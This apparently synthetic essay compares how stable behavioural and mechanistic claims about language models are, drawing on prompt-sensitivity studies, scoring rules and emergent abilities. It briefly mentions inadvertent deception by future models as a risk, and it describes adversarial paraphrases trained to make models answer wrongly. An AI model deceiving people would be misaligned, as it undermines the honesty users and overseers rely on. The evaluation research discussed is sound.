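# Are the behavioural regularities of language models more stable than mechanistic accounts of them?

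## What it means for a behavioural claim or a mechanistic claim to be stable

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a question or the opening of a sentence, and continues it one small piece at a time. Researchers make behavioural claims about what a model does, for example that it solves most of the problems in a set of school mathematics questions. They also make mechanistic claims about how it does it, for example which internal parts it uses to connect the name of a landmark to the name of a city. The field that studies how models work by breaking down their computation is called mechanistic interpretability.

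People tend to treat a model's behaviour as fact because anyone can read the output, and explanations of its workings as provisional because researchers have to piece them together by experiment. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, write that writers often contrast the field's "inner" subject matter with behaviour that anyone can observe from outside, and they call the dichotomy misleading at best. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a related habit among researchers, who often report test results as if they were general abilities.

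The less a claim changes when something that should not matter to it changes, the more stable it is. Stability is always relative to a particular kind of change, such as rewording a question or updating the model. We observe individual replies, but a behavioural claim such as "The model can do arithmetic" generalises over a great many replies, most of which nobody has ever seen, and that generalisation can fail. It is therefore an open question whether behavioural or mechanistic claims are more stable.

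### How a language model produces text

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the process for people outside the field. The program first splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four. The program maps each token to a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these lists one layer at a time. In each layer, an attention component lets the list at one position take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. A second component, the multilayer perceptron, transforms each list separately. Researchers call the list at a given layer and position an activation. After the last layer, the program converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs again.

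The program that runs a language model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, a researcher can record the activations as easily as the reply. A single recording of either text or activations is therefore an observation, while general claims about behaviour or mechanism are inferences from such recordings.

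### A behavioural regularity is also an inference

James Bogen and James Woodward argued in 1988 that scientific theories explain phenomena rather than data. Schindler recounts in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction* (2009) that, on their view, phenomena are usually unobservable and scientists infer them from data. *Data and phenomena* (2000) describes data as the observations that experimenters report, and phenomena as objective, stable features of the world. In this sense, a chat transcript is data. A behavioural regularity is at most a candidate phenomenon, and whether it is a phenomenon depends on whether it turns out to be stable.

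Written out in full, a behavioural regularity has this form:

> Model M, on inputs drawn from D, scored by S, at time T, does B at rate r.

M is a particular trained model. D is the range of inputs that the claim covers, including their wording and layout. S is the scoring rule, the procedure for marking an output right or wrong or giving it a number. T is the date, which matters because a company can change the model it offers under a given name. B is the kind of output the claim is about, and r is how often it occurs.

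Most of the evidence for such claims comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a scoring rule, and its makers offer the score as a measure of something more general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. In its example, GSM8K, the questions are grade-school word problems, the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer, and the score is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The questions are in effect a sample from a much larger set that could have been asked. Of the papers reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is low for a literature that generalises from samples.

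One common behavioural claim is that a model can do arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, concluded that the model showed "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic", based on ten small tests. For two-digit addition, the researchers asked 2,000 questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", using pairs of whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99, and counted only exact answers as correct. With several worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 100% on this test, 80.2% on three-digit addition, about 25% on four-digit sums, 9 to 10% on five-digit sums and 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. Its score also depended on the number of worked examples. On four-digit addition, it scored 4.0% with none, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several.

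We can't say whether GPT-3 could "do arithmetic" until we specify D. One fully specified true claim is that in 2020 the largest GPT-3 model gave the right sum 100% of the time, scored by exact match, when given several worked examples and then a question asking for the sum of two random whole numbers below 100. Most purposes don't require this much detail, but when a detail is left out, it can change without anyone noticing, and the claim changes with it.

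Behavioural claims about better models still need to specify their conditions. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores of 98.5 to 100% for four open models on simple addition and subtraction, but "simple" still needs a definition. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on those problems would not predict performance on larger numbers.

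### Aggregate and item-level stability

Even with every term filled in, r is an average, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. Aggregate stability means that the average score stays the same after a change, while item-level stability means that the model answers the same items correctly each time. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of a net gain of two percentage points, which may consist of 100 items that the new model answers more reliably and 80 that it answers less reliably. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for models shrunk to save memory, whose scores can be identical before and after compression although individual answers differ. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the fact that separate models with similar accuracy can succeed on different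 items.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put the distinction into symbols. Their irrelevant change is extra text in front of the question. Let Δᵢ be the resulting change in the probability that the model answers item i correctly. Over N items, the aggregate change is

Δ = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

and the item-level instability is

I = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Suppose a test has two items, and the probability of a right answer rises by 0.3 on one and falls by 0.3 on the other. Then Δ is 0, and I is 0.3.

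When a company offers a model only through an online service, researchers typically estimate these probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times per model, because a single switch from right to wrong may be due to chance. Chance also inflates I, since absolute values never cancel, so the measure comes out above zero even if the change had no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate how large I would be from chance alone by comparing batches of answers to the unaltered question, and subtract that amount.

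The kind of stability needed depends on the claim. A stable average score may be enough to rank models, but someone explaining why a model gets a particular question right needs the model to keep answering it correctly.

### What a mechanistic account claims

A mechanistic account is a claim about which internal parts or computations of a model produce a behaviour. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), such an explanation must identify the component parts, their causal interactions, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. Even an exact description of the behaviour is not enough. The account often identifies a circuit, a small set of components and connections thought to produce one particular behaviour.

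Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, offer a made-up circuit that is about as simple as circuits get. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention component in one layer copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A single unit in the next layer, a neuron, responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters. (Real circuits are typically much messier.)

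A researcher could discover this by activation patching, which means replacing an internal value in one run with its value from another run to measure the effect on the output. She runs the model on "Nobel Peace" and stores the activations. Then she runs it on random words that do not lead to "Prize", overwriting one activation with the stored value. If the model now predicts "Prize", that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. She can also do the reverse, overwriting an activation in the "Nobel Peace" run with one from the random-word run. If the model no longer predicts "Prize", the original activation was necessary. She repeats this for every component of interest.

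Breaking the "Nobel Peace" run one piece at a time identifies the attention component, the neuron and both input words, since the completion depends on all of them, but repairing the random-word run the same way identifies only the neuron. Restoring the attention component by itself doesn't bring back the completion, because "Peace" is still missing.

### Behaviour, mechanism and account

Only the researcher's list changed between those two experiments; nothing inside the imaginary model did. It therefore helps to distinguish the behaviour (what the model outputs), the mechanism (whatever happens in the network as it produces that output) and the account (what a researcher asserts about the mechanism). People blur the mechanism and the account when they use "the circuit" to mean both something in the network and the diagram in the paper.

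The comparison has to be between a behavioural regularity and a mechanistic account, because both are claims that people make and sometimes retract. Such a claim is stable if it has needed little correction. The mechanism itself can change, for instance when someone trains the model further, but it is not a claim, so it cannot be mistaken.

The arithmetic example shows how easily a behavioural claim can turn into a mechanistic one. GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* takes this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling a table. The carrying errors are behaviour, but the attempted calculation is a rough account of the mechanism, inferred without examining the network's internals. *Modular Arithmetic* gives an account based on those internals, in which models process digits along separate pathways according to their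 position in the number.

Mechanistic accounts also depend on behavioural evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers often infer what a component does by intervening on it and observing the output. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) asks researchers to state exactly which aspect of behaviour a mechanism predicts. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold for the prompts in the experiment and don't support claims about behaviour on other prompts. A full statement of a mechanistic account would therefore name the model, the prompts, the method of intervention and the measure of its effect, as well as the components. Two accounts that name different components may still be compatible. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and think the useful division depends on the researcher's purpose.

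### Which changes a fair comparison applies

Educational testing has long used generalizability theory to be specific about stability. The theory, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies to language models that mark essays, splits the variation in scores among raters, tasks and occasions. A mark can then be described as steady across occasions but unsteady across raters, rather than simply as stable or unstable. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) add in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that choosing what to vary is already a theoretical commitment. Someone who studies a pattern across models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, implicitly treats seed-specific details as noise.

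For language models seven changes matter most, and each of them has a version for either kind of claim.

| Change | Test of a behavioural regularity | Test of a mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ask the same questions in other words or another layout | Repeat the patching on reworded prompts |
| Scoring | Give partial credit instead of requiring an exact match | Measure the effect of a patch with a different number |
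| Fresh items | Write new questions of the same kind | Write new prompts of the same kind |
| Model version | Repeat the test on the successor | Repeat the analysis on the successor |
| Further training | Train the model on a small set of examples and test again | Train it in the same way and look for the same components |
| Resampled data | Redraw items at random from the existing set and recompute the rate | Redraw prompts at random from the existing set and search for the circuit again |
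| Choice of method | Read off the probability of the right option instead of sampling answers | Patch in the other direction, or overwrite with zeros |

The scoring and method rows matter for mechanistic claims. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) cautions that changing either the scoring or the method can change the results.

Suppose a researcher rewords 500 questions and the model's accuracy falls. She then reruns a patching experiment on its original prompts and finds the same circuit as before. It would be a mistake to conclude that the mechanistic account is more stable, because she tested only the behavioural claim under a change. This mistake is easy to make because behavioural and mechanistic studies usually test their claims differently. Most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single point in its training, according to Biderman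 and colleagues. Many mechanistic accounts have therefore never been tested on a second model. Outsiders also cannot patch a model whose activations its owner keeps private, so they cannot test both claims under the same change on many commercial systems.

The behavioural and mechanistic claims being compared must also be similarly precise. Otherwise, any difference in their stability will mostly reflect the difference in precision. "Some attention components matter" will stay true through almost any change to a model, but "Neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects", which Biderman and colleagues give as an example of describing a mechanism at the wrong level, may not hold after retraining. Likewise, the behavioural claim "good at sums" is more likely to stay true than "80.2% on three-digit addition".

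The change used to test a claim must also be one that should not matter, which depends on what the claim covers. Going from two-digit to five-digit sums does not test a claim about two-digit sums. A model update is harder to classify, because a claim that people keep making about a product by name should still hold after the update, while a claim about one dated version does not apply to its successor. Even when a behavioural claim and a mechanistic claim are tested with the same change, the results are in different units. Those for a rate are in percentage points and those for a circuit are a list of components, and neither can be converted into the other. Researchers can still check whether each claim, as its author worded it, would remain true after the change.

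## Changing the format or wording of the prompt

Formatting a test question for a model involves small decisions, such as whether to write "Passage:" or "PASSAGE" and whether to label the options with letters or Roman numerals. Papers rarely reported these decisions because researchers assumed they made little difference. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*.

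### Punctuation and layout

They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. Its basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text of the question. A format joins several fields with a connector such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars. For lists of options, the grammar also covers the numbering style and the brackets around each number. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so a researcher can put "Passage" in capitals but can't replace it with "Text".

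Spread is the best score minus the worst score of one model on one task across equivalent formats:

spread = max acc(pᵢ) − min acc(pᵢ)

where acc(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy with format pᵢ. If the spread is 10 points, one researcher could report 60% and another 70% for the same model on the same questions, and neither would have made a mistake.

Sclar and colleagues measured spread on 53 classification tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice. They used open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, drew 10 formats at random for each task, and kept the worked examples in the prompt the same throughout. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The largest reported spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

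Some of the changes that produced these numbers are tiny. In one task, the model sorts short passages by the type of stereotype they contain. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Spread is the distance between two extremes, so it grows as researchers try more formats. A search through 320 formats gave a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the maximum 56.2. Two formats picked at random will usually differ by less than the spread. Changing a single element of a format, such as one separator, moved accuracy by 5 points or more in 11% of cases.

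The format could also change which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the probability that it lost by at least 2 points in another was 0.141. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a significant result in one format did not rule out the opposite result in another.

Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so agreeing on one good format would not solve this. The researchers also could not find good formats by making small improvements. When they changed a format twice, one element at a time, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce.

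The format also affects the model's internal activations. A classifier given LLaMA-2-7B's last-layer activations could identify, with at least 98% accuracy, which of ten formats a prompt used. A mechanistic account based on one format may therefore partly describe the effects of that format, which is a reason to look for circuits with reworded prompts as well.

### Whether the scoring rule is to blame

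Sclar and colleagues mostly scored by probability ranking. The researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to each option and takes the highest as its choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity researchers report comes from rigid scoring rules such as this one and exact text matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong for using a synonym.

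They tested seven models, four small open ones and three commercial ones, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, which GPT-4o had written by paraphrasing an original. The templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requests for the answer, but the question stayed the same. The researchers then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and classified whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

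On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the conventional accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 28 percentage points with conventional scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of the models more consistent across templates. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

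The improvement was smaller on other benchmarks. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level ones. Hua and colleagues also report judge-scored correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 for these two benchmarks, but those figures include the three commercial models. If the commercial models nearly always score highest, including them raises the correlation without making the order of the other four more reliable.

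A judge isn't always necessary. The conventional scoring software for MATH, a set of competition problems, already recognises mathematically equal expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with or without a judge.

Models' high sensitivity to prompt templates is itself a behavioural regularity, and for these models it depended heavily on the scoring rule. Apparent jumps in ability as models grow can also depend on the scoring rule. Individual answers were still unstable after the scoring changed. The researchers had people mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict with all 12 templates. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

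On ARC-Challenge, the marked replies came from Gemma-2, whose judge-scored average hardly changed across templates. Even so, seven of the 50 questions got different verdicts depending on the template. Hua and colleagues take the agreement between templates as evidence that wording has minimal impact on correctness, which is fair for the average scores but not for the individual answers.

Judge models have prompts too, and *JudgeSense* (2026) examines how much of the sensitivity to prompts moves to the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers gave judges two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured the same answer under both on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that changing the judge's prompt changed results by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model, but the effect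 did not carry over consistently to another pairing.

These results probably don't undermine those of Hua and colleagues. Checking a reply against a known correct answer is easier than deciding which of two answers is better. Their human markers also agreed closely with the judge, and switching the judge to GPT-4o-mini left the ARC-Challenge results almost unchanged.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

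*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, revised October 2026), a study from Meta, made 15 harsher changes to the prompts of existing benchmarks, in four groups. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Group | Alterations | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
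|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, stray spaces, missing common words, merged or split words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.08 to 9.42 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41 to 21.61 |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional appeal or explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.79 to 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording by GPT-4o | 0.38 | 5.66 | about 0 to 1.18 |

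On unaltered prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.0%. Random runs of spaces lowered Opus's score the most, by 6.49 points. Typos lowered it by 4.28 points, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19. Padding with spaces or line breaks raised it slightly.

The averages cover only six benchmarks, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval is 0.69 to 12.35 points for GPT-5's loss under paraphrase and 4.08 to 17.22 points for its word-level loss.

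The researchers count an alteration as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the reader still has the information needed to find it. They used a judge model to check 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level alterations and found a problem in only five. But the default typo setting alters each word with 50% probability. Someone could still work out what such a question means, but few people write like that, so the word-level results describe behaviour under heavier noise than ordinary carelessness would produce.

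Two open models also took tests that require a written solution. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut the score of Alibaba's Qwen-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied the stray spaces into their code, which split variable and function names, so the programs no longer ran. On GSM8K's word problems, padding cut Qwen-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 4.5 points from padding on the same problems and gained 11.8 from augmentation.

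A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any change of order, however small. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94, and two separate swaps lower it to 0.89. When the prompt had no worked examples, most alterations gave average correlations between 0.80 and 0.91, roughly what two or three swaps would produce. Padding disrupted the rankings more, giving correlations of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Gentler changes can affect rankings less than scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered performance significantly but left leaderboard rankings largely intact.

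### Separating wording from difficulty

Spread and standard deviation both compare average scores, so they miss changes in individual answers that cancel out. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance of the individual results into a part due to the items and a part due to the wording.

Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers item i correctly under wording j, and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the fraction of wordings under which the model gets item i right, and let p be its accuracy over all items and wordings. The total variance is the average of (Yᵢⱼ − p)². Each difference has two parts:

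Yᵢⱼ − p = (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p)

Now square both sides and average over the wordings of item i. The cross term drops out, because Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ averages to zero for each item. Since Y is always 0 or 1, the average of (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and by the same reasoning the total variance is p(1 − p). Averaging over all N items gives

p(1 − p) = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p)² + (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The sum of (pᵢ − p)² is the item component. It is large when the model nearly always gets some items right and nearly always gets others wrong. The sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the wording component, which is zero only if no item's verdict changes with the wording. Dividing the wording component by the total variance gives the wording share, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score.

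Suppose a test has four items and the researcher asks each in four wordings:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| Item 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Item 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| Item 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

Overall accuracy p is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The item component is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.125. The wording component is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. Half the variance comes from wording, even though the spread and standard deviation of the scores are both zero.

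*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any system, but it changed their answers on 8% to 23% of the items. A hospital would want the same answer for the same sample however a doctor phrased the question.

A high wording share doesn't imply a stable average, though. If a model got all four items right under wordings A and B and all four wrong under C and D, the wording share would be 100%, but accuracy would swing from 100% to 0%. The share measures how often verdicts change, so a researcher still has to check the scores to see whether the changes cancel out.

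Romanou and colleagues found a wording share of about half for most of the open models and more than 25% for the two commercial ones. The share was over half on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and on GPQA. On the other four benchmarks, more of the variance came from the items. They suggest that many models have reached similar levels on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording.

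These shares are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. Chance inflates the wording component, just as it inflates the item-level instability I. An item whose answer is effectively a coin toss adds close to the maximum. A full decomposition has a third component for differences between runs of the same prompt, but as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, these can't be measured with a single run.

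That noise can be considerable. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) repeated identical prompts on a programming benchmark and found that differences between items accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance (the intraclass correlation), depending on the model. The remaining 5% to 41% came from repetition alone. The problem is probably smaller for Opus 4.5, which Romanou and colleagues ran at temperature zero, where the program almost always picks the most probable token.

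The study's results may also understate what GPT-5 can do when it reasons at length, because it ran with minimal reasoning. The multiple-choice tests required the model to put its answer letter inside a marker so that software could extract it. A model that knew the answer but formatted it wrongly could lose the point.

A separate analysis of Opus 4.5 left out replies from which the software could not extract an answer. Across typos, missing common words and runs of spaces, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. In the main results, the average loss for the same three alterations was 5.1 points. Unreadable replies may explain part of the difference, but the separate analysis also appears to pool all the questions instead of giving each benchmark equal weight. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss only slightly, to 2.4 points.

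### How far the two studies conflict

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models, while Romanou and colleagues conclude that even frontier models remain sensitive. But Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around an intact question, whereas Romanou and colleagues often damaged the question itself. The studies' results were most alike where they made the most similar changes. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of Opus 4.5 and all six open models by at most 1.2 points on average. It lowered GPT-5's score by more, but the confidence interval for GPT-5 is wide.

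The item-level results are also closer than they look. To measure agreement between templates, Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For right-or-wrong verdicts under n templates, kappa converts directly into the wording share:

wording share = (1 − κ) × (n − 1)/n

The study used 12 templates, and its kappas ranged from 0.67 on GPQA Diamond to 0.79 on SimpleQA. Wording therefore accounted for about 30% of the variance on GPQA Diamond and 19% on SimpleQA, even with mild rewording and human marking. These estimates are rough because they come from one model and 50 questions per benchmark, but they are much closer to the "over 25%" that Romanou and colleagues report for commercial models than the opposing conclusions suggest. Typos and padding may explain much of the higher shares for open models, since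 harsher alterations automatically raise the score.

The disagreement is about average scores, and padding is the clearest case. Quotation marks may mainly stop small models from presenting their answer in the required form, or they may disrupt the model's choice of answer. Rescoring the replies to the padded prompts with a judge would show which explanation is right, because a judge would recover many of the lost points only in the first case. A more lenient scoring rule would be irrelevant to the programming test. The claim at issue was that the model could write working code, and a program with broken names doesn't run even if a judge can see that its logic is correct.

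Which rewordings should leave the answer unchanged depends on the purpose of the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompts as equivalent only if they keep the same benchmark content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Typos alter the content, and switching from lettered to numbered options alters the answer format, so neither of the studies above fully meets this standard. The standard suits someone who wants to measure knowledge precisely, but a company whose customers often make typos has good reason to include them in its tests.

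### The wording and order of the answer options

Probability ranking has a further weakness when the options are phrases rather than letters. A model may give the right option a low probability simply because it contains unusual words. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested for this by training models from scratch on the same material in different words. One set learned from English text, another from a Spanish machine translation of it, and a further English model from text translated into Spanish and back.

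If the models have learned the same things, they should get the same scores, but under standard scoring their scores differed. On MMLU, the 3-billion-parameter English model scored 3.8 points higher than its Spanish counterpart. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the ordinary English model scored 4.4 points higher than the one trained on back-translated text.

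The researchers' remedy, ParaEval, gives every option several phrasings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up to five alternatives for each, keeping the meaning the same. The score of option i is then that of its most probable phrasing:

sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

where q is the question and aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th phrasing of the option. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. This reduced the gap on MMLU from 3.8 points to 0.5. On HellaSwag, the gap between the two English models went from 4.4 points in favour of the ordinary one to 1.3 points in favour of the other. Larger open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, also had smaller gaps between English and Spanish under the new scoring.

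When the researchers used the best phrasing of the correct option and left the wrong ones alone, accuracy on the ARC science questions rose by about 8 to 14 points. They interpret this as knowledge that the original wording had hidden, but the gain is weaker evidence for that than it seems. The correct answer had up to six chances to score highest and each wrong answer had only one, which would raise the score of a model that was guessing. When only the wrong options had several phrasings, accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points.

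ParaEval treats all options alike, and absolute scores sometimes fell under it. The one-billion-parameter English model's score on ARC-Easy, the easier version of the test, dropped from 72.3% to 70.5%. The researchers suggest that clumsy wording had previously made some wrong options easy to dismiss.

The shrinking gaps are better evidence, although they depend on the models having learned the same things from differently worded text. In one supporting check, the English and Spanish models scored 33.1% and 33.2% on ARC-Easy when they had to write out their answers instead of ranking options. Both scores are low, however, partly because the researchers required an exact match.

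The order of the options can also matter. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinionated text, then used multiple-choice questions to measure how much the models agreed with certain values. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the direction in which agreement changed with the mixture. Even an imprecise behavioural claim, such as "more of this text makes the model agree more", could therefore be true with one order and false with the other.

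### Tests on newer models

Sensitivity to wording persists in models released after Claude Opus 4.5. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typos to questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model's standard and thinking modes were almost equally accurate on the original questions, but the typos lowered the thinking mode's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points, the largest loss of any commercial configuration in the study. The paper concludes that reasoning increases the loss. However, Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning slightly reduced it for Opus 4.5, and the GPT-5.4 results come from samples of only 100 questions, so it is too early to generalise about the effect of reasoning.

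Other behaviour was steadier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models choices such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded the prompts, and 262 of the 285 rewordings passed the researchers' checks. The researchers found no statistically reliable shift in what the models tended to choose, which is evidence that the models' overall preferences are stable when prompts are carefully paraphrased.

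The result can look worse when someone searches for rewordings that cause errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning of a factual question but lead another model to answer it wrongly. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but they still failed in the worst case. One such failure is enough to disprove the claim that a model gets a fact right however the question is worded, though it may still be true that the model usually gets it right.

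The ranking of the most recent models can also change with the wording of a prompt. *AlienBench* (2026) used six wordings of a prompt asking models to invent a creature from another planet, and judges scored the creature's structural novelty. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash under two of the wordings, and lower than both under another two. Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across the wordings. The rewordings used different terms for the creature and the planet, so some of the variation may come from slight differences in meaning. The task is also open-ended, with no correct answer to limit how much the replies vary.

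## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow

The scoring rule also affects comparisons between models of different sizes. In 2022, researchers collected cases in which small language models failed a task completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. A year later, another group argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper contrasts this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's cross-entropy loss from its size and training. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a text, so a lower loss means better predictions. The loss falls smoothly as models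 grow, but nobody would have predicted an emergent ability by extending such a trend from smaller models.

The evidence was a set of plots in which each point is a separate model. The horizontal axis shows the computation used to train the model, which roughly tracks its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the vertical axis shows its test score. For an emergent ability, scores stay near the level of random guessing as computation increases, then rise well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but much better at 70 to 280 billion.

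Wei and colleagues give an example of why a lack of improvement as models grow doesn't mean that even larger models will fail. Given one worked example in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign they had proposed. If researchers can't predict which abilities a larger model will have, they may also fail to foresee its dangers. Wei and colleagues mention inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as risks that might appear only in future models.

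Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. The researchers raised the scoring objection themselves, noting that exact matching could make small improvements look like a jump, and that on six BIG-Bench tasks the cross-entropy loss improved even at sizes where the score stayed near chance. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer for the model to get partly right.

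### How steady improvement can produce a steep curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a simple mathematical model. Suppose that the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that the model gets a token right then rises smoothly too, since p = exp(−loss). Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the scoring rule requires every token to be right. If the tokens are independent of each other, then

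exact-match score ≈ pᴸ

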